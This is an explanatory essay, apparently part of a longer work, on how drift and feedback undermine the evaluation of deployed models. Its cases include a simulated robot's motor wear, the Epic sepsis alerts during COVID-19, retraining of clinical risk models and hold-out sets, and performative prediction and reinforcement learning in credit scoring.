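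Coverage is another problem. *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference* (2025) points out that sustained use of a policy can lead to states that are rare in the data, even if the experiment chose every action at random. In the example, the robot has run about 20 times by the end of the 100-day log. After 100 more days under the new policy, it would have run about 100 times. The log contains no robot in that condition, so an interval for day 200 would have to rely on the rule of change rather than on similar cases.

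*Estimation of Treatment Effects Under Nonstationarity via the Truncated Policy Gradient Estimator* (Johari, Peng and Xing, 2025) comes closest to a solution. Its method gives confidence intervals from one run of a drifting system in which each action affects later conditions. At each step, the experiment randomly picks one of two options. The estimator totals the reward over the $k$ steps starting with each use of an option and compares these totals between the two options, so it includes some later effects. Johari and colleagues tested it on simulations of a hospital emergency department and of New York taxis. With a suitable $k$, it had much less bias and variance than methods that assume a stationary environment.

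The method requires the influence of each action to fade at least as fast as a geometric series. A crowded emergency department eventually clears, whatever caused the crowding, but motor wear is permanent. If a new robot ran or walked on the toss of a coin, the comparison would favor running by 1.2 with $k=10$ and walking by 1.9 with $k=50$, changing sign at $k=25$. Because the interval describes the average result for the chosen $k$, a long trial analyzed with $k=10$ would produce a narrow interval entirely on the wrong side of zero. Johari and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, and they aim to estimate the effect during the experiment, not afterwards.

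Other recent work covers only part of the problem. In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, rewards depend on the date and the present action but not on earlier actions, so they can't reflect wear. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025) combines outside influences with the effects of a learner's own actions, but it analyzes how well the learner's results carry over from one step to the next and doesn't estimate the performance of an untried policy. None of these methods provides a valid interval for a new policy that causes lasting wear.

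A developer can avoid part of the dilemma by trying the new policy for a while, because the cause of drift doesn't matter when a policy is evaluated on its own data. In the example, a 25-day trial in which the robot runs on four fifths of days would measure the daily decline with a standard error of about 0.02. The declines under the two policies differ by about 0.05, so the trial would probably show that the new policy wears the robot faster. The wild bootstrap could then put an interval around a forecast with the right slope, although the interval would be somewhat too narrow, because each random decision to run leaves lasting wear and the errors are not independent. The robot would lose 18 percent of its performance during the trial, compared with 5 percent over the same period under the old policy, and the trial would not detect wear that doesn't yet affect the score.

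## Hospital risk models under sudden change and under their own effects

The robot's motors wore out only in simulation, where researchers could copy the robot to check a forecast, but hospitals use their models on real patients. A clinical risk model uses test results and other records to estimate a patient's chance of an event such as a heart attack or death. Developers evaluate it by comparing its predictions with what happened to past patients. The model issues a warning, and doctors and nurses decide what to do, so the policy is the warning together with the staff's response. An episode is one patient's stay.

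### Sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals use, scores patients and alerts staff when a score is high. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They used the same alert threshold everywhere, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and lined up the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case. These are some of the weeks:

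| Week starts, in days from first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −56 | 10,302 | 881 | 9% |
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35 percent while daily alerts rose by 43 percent. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and Wong and colleagues say that this can explain the higher share of patients with alerts. But the drop in patient numbers alone can't explain it. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would have come from only 14 percent of the remaining patients. The other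 410 alerts a day must have another cause, most obviously the arrival of COVID-19 patients.

Nurses at the University of Michigan reported that the model was alerting too often, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) write in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the hospital's committee for clinical AI made the decision. The paper calls the alerts spurious and explains that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

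Wong and colleagues counted alerts but didn't measure their accuracy, so we can't tell from the counts whether the alerts were spurious. They point out that even correct alerts are disruptive when a hospital is short of staff, and that many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections. Michigan therefore had reason to pause the alerts whether or not the model had become less accurate.

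### Why earlier data couldn't forecast it

A straight line fitted to the eight weeks before the first case predicts 989 alerts a day for the week starting on day 21, and the average of those weeks predicts 921. The actual figure was 1,363, well above both. The line came slightly closer only because alerts happened to be rising a little over those eight weeks.

A longer record wouldn't have helped, because it would have been the same whether or not the virus later reached the United States. A hospital could have learned from news abroad that its patients were about to change, but it had no records of COVID-19 patients to show how the model would score them.

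Monitoring could have caught the change early. A common rule in quality control raises an alarm when a figure exceeds its usual average by more than three standard deviations. If an analyst applies this rule to the 24 hospitals, with the same eight weeks as the baseline, the share of patients with an alert crosses the limit in the week starting on day 7. The number of alerts per day was still normal then, because the hospitals were emptying, and it crosses its own limit only in the week starting on day 21. Michigan's nurses were complaining at about that stage of their own outbreak. (One hospital's figures would be noisier than the total for 24, so its alarm might come later.)

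An alarm of this kind shows that something has changed, but someone still has to decide whether to switch the model off. Switching it off can lead to deaths. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combines 18 studies and finds a 19 percent lower risk of death where emergency departments used sepsis alerts (confidence interval 9 to 29 percent). For unexpected events such as new diseases, Finlayson and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's performance, giving clinicians an easy way to report problems, and then retraining the model or temporarily deactivating it, depending on the cause. The hospital can do this fast enough only if it has decided beforehand who may switch the model off and on what evidence.

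Many hospitals seem poorly prepared for drift. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review from 2026, cites a national sample of US hospitals in which 58.1 percent monitored their models after introducing them in 2024, and 47.4 percent did not evaluate accuracy after deployment. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, also from 2026, notes that US and European regulators stress monitoring without specifying how to detect a decline in performance. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends that monitoring have a named owner and "stop rules". *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, from September 2026, found only a few recent reports of monitoring systems in operation, although researchers have proposed many detection methods.

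### A warning that prevents what it predicts

The pandemic was passive drift. A useful warning also causes active drift, because staff act on it.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients and gives each a 40 percent risk of deteriorating. The estimate is correct, because 40 of them would deteriorate under usual care. Because of the warning, staff treat all 100, and the treatment prevents deterioration in half of the 40.

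| | Deteriorate | Stay well | Event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the warning | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| With the warning and treatment | 20 | 80 | 20% |

The hospital's records contain only the second row. An evaluator who compares the predicted 40 percent with the recorded 20 percent will conclude that the model overstates risk by a factor of two. With a perfect treatment, the recorded rate would be zero and the model would look even worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in a model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure. When doctors prevent the fall with fluids and hydrocortisone, the prediction counts as an error. To observe both rows, an evaluator would have to run the same patients twice, which is possible in the diabetes simulator but not on a ward.

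The recorded 20 percent could also have a different cause. Perhaps the hospital now admits healthier patients, only 20 of the 100 would have deteriorated anyway, and the treatment does nothing. In that case the model overestimates risk and should be retrained. The two causes produce identical records but call for opposite responses, so a shut-off rule based on the event rate would also switch off a model that is helping patients. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists telling the two causes apart as a problem that needs more research.

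### Retraining on the altered record

Suppose the hospital issues a warning when the predicted risk is at least 30 percent, and retrains the model each year on the latest year's records. After the year in the table, the retrained model gives these patients a risk of 20 percent, so the hospital stops issuing warnings for them. Without warnings, 40 in every 100 deteriorate the next year. The next retrained model therefore gives them a risk of 40 percent, and the warnings resume. Although each new model summarizes its training data correctly, in alternate years 20 more patients per 100 deteriorate than would have with warnings.

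If doctors adjust their treatment to the size of the predicted risk, the cycle may settle down instead, depending on how strongly they respond to the prediction. But a stable prediction can still mislead. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient with a 50 percent risk if untreated and 10 percent if treated. Doctors respond to a score of 30 percent with moderate treatment, which brings the true risk to 30 percent. The prediction now matches the outcome, so retraining won't change it, but the patient gets milder treatment than a 50 percent risk calls for.

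Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated retraining with the records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. Their preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), describes the procedure in detail. They divided the records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death on one period, and simulated its use in the next. To simulate warnings that worked, they changed the record from death to survival in a set fraction (from 5 to 75 percent) of the cases where the model correctly predicted death. They then retrained the model with the altered records included and repeated the process.

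After each retraining, Vaid and colleagues set the model's threshold to catch 90 percent of deaths, so the damage shows up in *specificity*, the share of survivors for whom the model raises no alarm. They report that specificity fell by 9 to 39 percent in relative terms after a single retraining. In the preprint, specificity was 0.44 when none of the correct warnings had prevented a death and 0.27 when 5 percent had. At the lower figure, 73 of every 100 survivors would get a false alarm, up from 56.

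Prevented deaths may not account for all of this loss. The preprint's main runs also changed 1 percent of the correct all-clears into deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglected because the model had rated them safe. If 100 of 1,000 patients die, a model that catches 90 percent of deaths gives 90 correct warnings, and at a specificity of 0.44 it gives about 400 correct all-clears. At the lowest setting, prevention changes 5 percent of the warnings, which is four or five records, and neglect changes almost as many, since 1 percent of the all-clears is four. Vaid and colleagues state that retraining damages the model even with little or no neglect, but the figures of 0.44 and 0.27 come from runs that included neglect.

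The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as in the example of the 100 patients. Using one model can also distort the records used to train another. When Vaid's group simulated the use of a model for acute kidney injury, which can lead to death, a mortality model they trained afterwards had 8 to 15 percent less specificity. That model tended to overestimate risk, so the error can go in either direction. When both models were in use at once, acting on one model's prediction could make the other's out of date, and each lost between 1 and 28 percent of its effective accuracy.

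All these losses come from simulations, and Vaid and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital rarely knows in advance how often staff will follow a model or how well the treatment will work. Evidence from real hospitals supports the first step of the mechanism, that warnings change outcomes. Besides the lower mortality with sepsis alerts in emergency departments, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) cites a sepsis system called TREWS, which led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner and reduced deaths in hospital.

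### Better accuracy with worse care

Rising accuracy can be a sign of harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical center that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. It trains a model to predict six-month survival and reserves the treatment for patients with good prospects, who have slow-growing tumors. The patients it leaves untreated have fast-growing tumors, which respond better to radiotherapy.

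To put numbers on the paper's example, suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumors, and 70 percent of them survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumors, 50 percent survive with treatment and 30 percent without it. The center used to treat everyone. Under the new policy, 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumors die within six months, yet the model's predictions get better by the usual measure, the *AUC*. This is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the policy has widened the gap in survival that the model predicts.

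Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simple setting with two groups of patients, that a model is useless for treatment decisions if its predicted risks match the outcomes both before and after its introduction, because the continued match means the model has not changed anything. A hospital that keeps only models whose predictions continue to match the outcomes would therefore discard the ones that help.

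This is why *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, a 2026 review, recommends evaluating whether care guided by a model produces better outcomes than usual care. A randomized trial can test this. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole hospitals or units to use the model or not, but warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. The 2026 review proposes *target trial emulation*, in which analysts write the protocol for the trial they would have liked to run and reproduce it as closely as possible from existing records.

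### Estimating the risk without the warning

A trial can show whether the model helps, but the hospital will still need to update the model. To do that, it must estimate the risk under usual care (the first row of the table).

Hospitals could record which warnings staff acted on, and Vaid and colleagues call for them to start promptly. In their simulations, neither adding this record to the model's inputs nor removing the affected patients from the training data fully restored the model's performance. The models relied too heavily on the extra input, and removing patients took away many of the rare cases from which the model learns to recognize danger. If staff treated all 100 flagged patients in the example, none of them would remain in the training data.

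It's also hard to say what the record should contain. A surgeon who sees a high risk score and decides not to operate might have made the same decision without it. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can specify exactly which actions resulted from the score, and that most UK health services lack the systems to record them anyway.

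Analysts can instead model the risk a patient would have under each possible treatment, a method called *prediction under intervention*. Balcarcel and colleagues consider it a way to prevent the feedback, ideally with data from randomized trials. Analysts who use ordinary records have to assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, but doctors often act on things that are never recorded, such as how a patient looks.

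Feng and colleagues studied a simpler method, which monitors only the patients who received no extra treatment. Suppose 40 of 100 flagged patients would deteriorate without extra treatment, and staff treat 50 of the 100. If staff choose without regard to who would deteriorate, 20 of the 50 untreated patients deteriorate, and the observed rate of 40 percent is correct. If staff recognize 30 of the 40 patients in danger and include them among the 50 they treat, only 10 of the untreated patients deteriorate, and the observed rate is 20 percent.

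Even in the second case, the figure can be useful for monitoring. If the staff's selection lowers the rate by the same amount every month, a rise from 20 to 30 percent still means that the patients' underlying risk has risen by 10 points. Feng and colleagues prove that standard monitoring remains valid under this assumption of constant bias. They tested their method on a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The method raised an alarm during the pandemic when they left the model unchanged, while a version they continually retrained stayed accurate. But the assumption can fail when staff come to trust a model more and change which flagged patients they treat.

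Data with a constant bias can be used to detect change but not to retrain a model, because a model trained on the untreated patients would learn the 20 percent. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore insist that a hospital deliberately create an unaffected group rather than use patients who had a score but went untreated.

### Withholding the score from some patients

A *hold-out set* is a randomly selected group of patients whose doctors never see a risk score. The hospital treats them according to usual practice and retrains the model on their records alone. It can also calculate their scores afterwards. If 40 percent of the high-scoring patients in the hold-out set deteriorate, but only 20 percent of the high-scoring patients whose doctors saw the scores do, the warning is working. If the rate is 20 percent in both groups, the patients have changed.

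The size of the hold-out set is a compromise. Suppose each of $n$ held-out patients loses a benefit worth $k$, and the model's remaining inaccuracy costs each of the $N$ patients $c/n$ on average. The total cost is

$$kn+\frac{cN}{n},$$

which is lowest at $n=\sqrt{cN/k}$. A population a hundred times as large then needs a hold-out set only ten times as large. This covers a single update. When risks keep drifting and the model needs repeated updates, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total cost can be kept to the order of $N^{2/3}$, while a score with a lasting bias costs something for every patient and so has a total proportional to $N$. Their proof assumes gradual drift, so it gives no assurance about an event like the pandemic.

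The ethical objection to withholding warnings is that a doctor who could have a useful warning is supposed to use it. In the example, the warning prevents deterioration in 20 of every 100 flagged patients. If a hospital flags 10,000 patients a year and withholds the warning for 500 of them, about 100 more patients deteriorate, and the hospital can estimate the untreated risk with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If it withholds the warning for only 100, about 20 more deteriorate, but the standard error rises to 4.9 points.

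Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without a hold-out set the score becomes inaccurate for everyone, so in many circumstances it would be unethical not to have one. Chislett and colleagues agree that hold-out sets are generally necessary but show how hard it is to make one fair. Asking for consent respects patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a model trained on them may be less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer. Holding out whole hospitals at random lets doctors use everything available at their hospital, but it makes the quality of care depend on where a patient lives.

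The reply is convincing when withholding a score does little harm, for instance when a doctor has years to notice a patient's risk of heart disease by other means. It is much weaker for sepsis, because a missed warning can be fatal within days. Chislett and colleagues accept that a hold-out set may be unjustifiable, even with consenting volunteers, if patients could come to harm without intervention. The better a warning works, the more it distorts the records and the more harm a hospital does by withholding it. Hospitals may therefore have to evaluate the most effective warnings using data from untreated patients or causal models, with assumptions they can't fully check.

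## Credit scoring when applicants respond to the model

People scored by a credit model can change their behavior in response to it. If a bank treats a large number of open credit lines as a sign of risk, applicants who know this can close a few before they apply. But the bank tested its model on records of people who had no reason to do so.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The paper treats the data as a function of the deployed model. Here the policy is the scoring model, and an episode is the period in which the bank uses it before retraining. The paper therefore assumes that the same model always produces the same population of applicants, regardless of when the bank deploys it or what it deployed before. This assumption is another form of higher-order stationarity, and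 it rules out lasting effects such as the wear on the robot's motors.

A policy is *performatively stable* if it is the best one for the environment its own deployment produces, with that environment held fixed. A bank that deploys a stable model, collects new data and retrains will get the same model back. A policy is *performatively optimal* if it performs best when each policy is evaluated in the environment it produces. The two policies can differ, and ordinary retraining targets only the stable one.

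### A simulated bank with real borrowers' records

Perdomo and colleagues took the records of 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring data set. About 45 percent of these people had defaulted on a loan. Each record contains ten features, such as age and monthly income. The bank predicts default with logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

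These borrowers never saw the model, so their response is simulated. Applicants can change three of the features: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open, and how many real-estate loans they have. They want a low predicted risk, but changing a feature has a cost that grows with the square of the change. If $x$ is the original value of a feature and $\theta$ is its coefficient, the applicant chooses the new value $x'$ that minimizes

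$$\theta x'+\frac{(x'-x)^2}{2\varepsilon},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x'=x-\varepsilon\theta .$$

A larger $\varepsilon$ means that features are cheaper to change. The changes don't affect whether anyone defaults.

Since all applicants shift a given feature by the same amount, the model still ranks them in the same order, but it underestimates everyone's risk. Suppose all three coefficients are 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 1. Every applicant's total falls by 0.75, so a predicted risk of 50 percent becomes 32 percent. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, it would become 49.8 percent.

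The simulated bank then retrained its model repeatedly, each time on the data that resulted from the previous version. For small $\varepsilon$ the model stopped changing after a few rounds, but for large $\varepsilon$ it never settled. In a smaller version with only two features, both of which applicants could change, Perdomo and colleagues could plot the loss for every possible model. Retraining ended close to the optimal model when the response was weak, but the model kept jumping back and forth when the response was strong.

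*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023), which describes a later simulation of the same kind, offers the intuition that retraining eventually leads the bank to rely less on the features that applicants can manipulate.

Both simulations make the bank's task easier than it is in practice, because real applicants don't know the coefficients, differ in what they can change, and may take months to react.

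### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{m}{L}.$$

$\varepsilon$ is the *sensitivity* of the data to the model. If the coefficients of two models are a distance $d$ apart, then turning one model's data into the other's requires moving the data points by at most $\varepsilon d$ on average. The $\varepsilon$ in the applicants' cost gives the data this sensitivity. The number $m$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the coefficients move away from their best values. The number $L$ is the maximum rate at which the slope of the loss changes when the coefficients or the data change.

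Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon L/m$. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold. Low curvature is a problem because a small change in the data can then move the best coefficients a long way.

In the credit simulation, the curvature comes from a penalty on large coefficients, and $m$ is 0.054. $L$ is at least 2, so the condition requires $\varepsilon$ to be below about 0.027. Of the values Perdomo and colleagues tried, only 0.01 meets it. They also tested a version in which the bank takes one small step towards the best model each round. None of their values met the stricter condition for that version, yet it still converged when $\varepsilon$ was small. A bank's model may therefore converge even when the condition isn't met.

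But the condition can't be weakened in general. Perdomo and colleagues construct problems in which retraining never settles if any part of it fails. They also give an example in which the outcome responds abruptly to the prediction and no stable model exists. The bank predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 0.5 and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0, much like the hospital that kept stopping and resuming its warnings. Each new model has zero error on the latest data but the largest possible error once deployed. Always predicting 0.5 would give a squared error of 0.25, the lowest possible here.

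### A stable policy that earns less than the best one

Even when retraining converges, the result can be worse than a policy the bank has already tried. Let a policy be a single number $x$, which we can think of as how heavily a lender relies on one feature. Each unit of reliance brings a return of $1-0.5z$, where $z$ is the policy that applicants are responding to. Relying on the feature also costs $x^2/2$. A test of policy $x$ while $z$ is in place therefore gives

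$$x(1-0.5z)-\frac{x^2}{2}.$$

The test's favorite is $x=1-0.5z$. Once the lender deploys $x$, applicants respond to $x$ instead of $z$, and the lender earns $x-x^2$.

In the untouched environment, $z$ is 0 and the return is 1 per unit. The best policy according to the test is $x=1$, with a score of 0.5. After deployment the return falls to 0.5 and the lender earns nothing. The lender then retrains on the new data, and continues like this:

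| Round | Deployed x | Score in the test beforehand | Earned once deployed | Return per unit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.195 | 0.234 | 0.688 |
| 5 | 0.688 | 0.236 | 0.215 | 0.656 |
| Limit | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.667 |

The best policy is $x=0.5$, which earns 0.25. The lender uses this policy in round 2, and it produces a return of 0.75. If the return is assumed to stay there, a policy of $x=0.75$ appears to earn 0.281, so the lender switches, and earnings fall to 0.188.

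The process settles at $x=0.667$, which earns 0.222. If someone now proposes going back to 0.5, the test multiplies 0.5 by the current return of 0.667 and subtracts the cost of 0.125, giving a score of 0.208. The lender rejects the proposal because this is less than 0.222. But the test doesn't account for applicants responding less to the lower policy, which would raise the return to 0.75.

An evaluation can thus be accurate about the policy in place and wrong about every alternative except $x=0$, which earns nothing in any environment. Checking past predictions against results wouldn't reveal the problem, because the gap between test score and earnings shrinks from 0.5 in round 1 to 0.02 in round 5. A lender who monitors only that gap would conclude that the evaluation had become reliable.

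### When the agent makes a series of decisions

In the credit model, the bank makes one decision per applicant. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extended the theory to agents that make many decisions in a row and whose deployed policy can change both the transition rules and the rewards.

Their simplest example has one state and two actions. If the policy takes action $a$ with probability $\theta$, the reward is $0.5-\varepsilon\theta$ for $a$ and $0.5+\varepsilon\theta$ for $b$. Always taking $b$ is stable and gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Taking $a$ a quarter of the time raises the average to $0.5+\varepsilon/8$, because taking $a$ more often increases the reward for $b$. No test in a fixed environment would rank this policy above always taking $b$, since $a$ has a lower reward than $b$ whenever $\theta > 0$.

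With several states, Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by how often it leads the agent to take each action in each state. Retraining finds the best set of frequencies under the latest transition rules and rewards. But total reward is linear in these frequencies, so a tiny change in rewards can make a completely different policy the best one. To prevent this, they subtract a penalty, $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared frequencies, which favors policies that spread their visits across states and actions. They prove that retraining converges if $\lambda$ is large enough relative to how strongly the environment responds to the policy.

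The $\lambda$ that the proof requires can be very large. With ten states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1 that don't respond to the policy, and transition rules with a sensitivity of only 0.001, the formula requires $\lambda$ to be above about 190,000. The penalty would then be at least 237,000 for any policy, while the total reward can't exceed 10. Training would therefore put almost all the weight on spreading the agent's visits evenly.

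In Mandal and colleagues' experiment, a learner steers a token across a grid to a goal, and other agents can override its moves. The penalty is 0.01 for an ordinary square, 0.5 for a hazardous one, and 0.05 for overriding a move. The other agents plan with slightly different maps of the grid, so their best route sometimes differs from the learner's. After each retraining, they adjust to the learner's new policy, and a steepness setting determines how abruptly. If one of two options is better by 0.01, the penalty for an ordinary step, they choose it 52 percent of the time at a steepness of 10 and 88 percent at 200.

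With $\lambda=1$, retraining converged when the response was smooth enough, but failed to converge at a steepness of 200. At a steepness of 10, it converged only if $\lambda$ was large enough, and larger values sped up convergence. When the learner had to estimate the environment from recorded runs, more runs brought it closer to the stable policy. The main plots track how much the policy changed between consecutive rounds, over 1,000 rounds, so they show whether retraining settles but not how much reward the other policies would have earned.

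The penalty also changes which policy is stable. In the lending example, a penalty of $0.25x^2$ would make retraining converge to $x=0.5$, the optimal policy, because that penalty happens to equal the lost earnings that the test doesn't measure. A penalty ten times as large would lead to $x=0.154$, which earns only 0.130. Choosing the right penalty requires knowing how strongly applicants respond, and a lender who knew that could calculate the best policy directly.

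*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extended the convergence result to environments with very many states, provided that a limited set of features describes their transition rules and rewards. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanović, 2025) extended it to data that an adversary has partly corrupted.

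### Responses that are not gradual

All these results assume a limit on how sharply the environment can respond. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) points out that such limits are hard to verify and can fail when the environment contains other agents, who may change their behavior abruptly. He then considers an agent that, without such a limit, draws its policy at random from a fixed mixture at the start of each episode. Earlier work had shown that, for single predictions, a suitable mixture is stable on average however abrupt the response is, but Mandal shows that this is not true for sequences of decisions.

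One version of his counterexample has ten steps with two actions each. In world A only action 1 is safe, in world B only action 2 is, and a single wrong action ends the episode with no reward. The environment always presents the world in which the deployed policy does worse. An agent that chooses almost evenly at random survives about once in 1,024 episodes. It can mix two such policies so that it meets each world half the time. Changing its behavior at a single step would then not help, since any gain in one world is offset in the other. But in a test that holds this even split fixed, an agent that always takes action 1 survives half the time. If the agent switches to that policy, the environment presents world B every time and it never survives.

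Mandal calls a mixture *locally stable* if small changes to the policies wouldn't help on average, and *globally stable* if no other policy would do better in the environments the mixture produces. An agent can always learn a locally stable mixture, however the environment responds. In the ten-step problem no mixture is globally stable, even though no policy can do better there than choosing at random. An alternative that does much better in a fixed-environment test therefore may not be better once the environment responds to it.

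For global stability, Mandal assumes that the transition rules stay within a certain range but can change abruptly within it. His guarantee still leaves a gap that more training doesn't close. With a discount factor of 0.9 and transition probabilities that differ from a reference by at most 0.01 in total, the gap can be as large as 9 out of a highest possible reward of 10.

### What it takes to find the best policy

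A lender who wants the optimal policy has to know how applicants respond or find out by deploying policies. If the lender in the example knows that the return falls linearly with $x$, one deployment is enough. The return was 1 before anyone responded and 0.5 at $x=1$, so it must be $1-0.5x$, and the best policy is $x=0.5$.

That calculation assumes the return falls in a straight line as $x$ rises. Suppose instead that applicants don't react until $x$ reaches 0.6, and the return then falls steadily to 0.5 at $x=1$. The lender would have made the same two observations. But the best policy would be 0.6, which would earn 0.42, while the calculated policy of 0.5 would earn 0.375.

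A lender can instead deploy slightly different policies and compare what they earn. At $x=0.6$ the original lender earns 0.24 and at $x=0.7$ only 0.21, so a lower value is better. This comparison requires no knowledge of the applicants, but each policy has to be in place long enough, and for enough people, that applicants respond to it. If the lender quietly applies 0.5 to one applicant in a hundred while the rest face 0.667, applicants will keep responding to 0.667, and the trial will reproduce the misleading score of about 0.21.

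Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of comparison into an algorithm for sequences of decisions. The algorithm tries a small random change to the current policy and, separately, the opposite change, then measures how well each altered policy performs in the environment it produces. The difference shows whether moving in the first direction improves performance. The algorithm averages over many random directions, moves the policy slightly in the best direction, and repeats.

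Chen and Huang prove that this algorithm reaches the optimal policy to any desired accuracy, under several assumptions. The transition rules and rewards must respond smoothly to the policy, without jumps or sudden changes in the strength of the response. Every policy must visit every state with at least some minimum frequency. The objective must also include a bonus for random behavior, and the bonus must be large enough to outweigh the environment's response. Without it, the algorithm could stop at a policy that no small change improves but that is far from the best. The policy it finds is optimal for the objective with the bonus, so it may be more random than the developer would like.

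The number of policy evaluations grows roughly with the fourth power of the desired accuracy, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. Each evaluation must also be four times as accurate. If an evaluation is a simple average over episodes, it needs 16 times as many episodes, which brings the total number of episodes to about 256 times the original.

Chen and Huang compared their algorithm with repeated retraining in a simulation with five states and four actions, where the reward for an action equals the probability with which the policy takes it. Both methods started from a policy that chooses all four actions equally often, and retraining never moved away from it. Every action has a reward of 0.25 under that policy, so a test in the fixed environment shows no difference between them. Chen and Huang's algorithm found policies with much higher performance. Without the bonus for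 randomness, always taking the same action would give a reward of 1 per step, four times that of the starting policy.

The algorithm ran for 401 rounds with 1,000 random directions each, or about 802,000 policy evaluations. The experiment took under two hours on a laptop. If real applicants needed one day to respond to each policy, the same evaluations would take almost 2,200 years.

The simulation is also far outside the conditions of the proof, which requires the result of Chen and Huang's formula to be zero or more. Here the bonus adds at most 2, while the response of the rewards alone subtracts at least 80,000. The algorithm's success is therefore encouraging evidence that it can work outside those conditions, but it comes from one small environment in which retraining gets stuck at the starting policy.

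### The case for accepting a stable policy

Given these difficulties, it is often sensible to settle for a stable policy. Most organizations already retrain their models, and they can do so without a theory of how people respond or deliberate trials of policies that look worse. If retraining converges, the bank also gets a model whose predictions match the outcomes that follow from using it.

The stable policy earns only slightly less than the optimal one when applicants respond weakly. If the return per unit in the lending example is $1-az$, where $a$ measures the strength of the response, the stable policy is $1/(1+a)$ and the optimal policy is $1/(1+2a)$. The stable policy then earns less than the optimal one by the fraction $a^2/(1+a)^2$.

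| Response strength a | Does retraining settle? | Stable x | Optimal x | Earnings lost at the stable policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Yes, within a few rounds | 0.909 | 0.833 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 0.667 | 0.500 | 11% |
| 0.9 | Yes, slowly | 0.526 | 0.357 | 22% |
| 1.0 | No, it alternates between 1 and 0 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 25% |

Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that if the loss has enough curvature and doesn't change too fast with the data, the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$. Mandal and colleagues show that in sequential problems, too, retraining with a suitable penalty approaches optimal performance as the response weakens.

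In the lending example, the lender can calculate the strength of the response from the retraining history. The policy moved by −0.5, then by +0.25, then by −0.125, so each step was half the size of the one before and $a$ is 0.5. If the policy swings back and forth for many rounds, the lender has reason to suspect that the stable policy is costly. Fast convergence is weaker evidence that the stable policy isn't costly, because in Chen and Huang's simulation retraining settled immediately on a policy that earned a quarter of the possible reward. A developer who can run a few full deployments near the stable policy can check whether earnings rise in one direction, as they do between 0.7 and 0.6.

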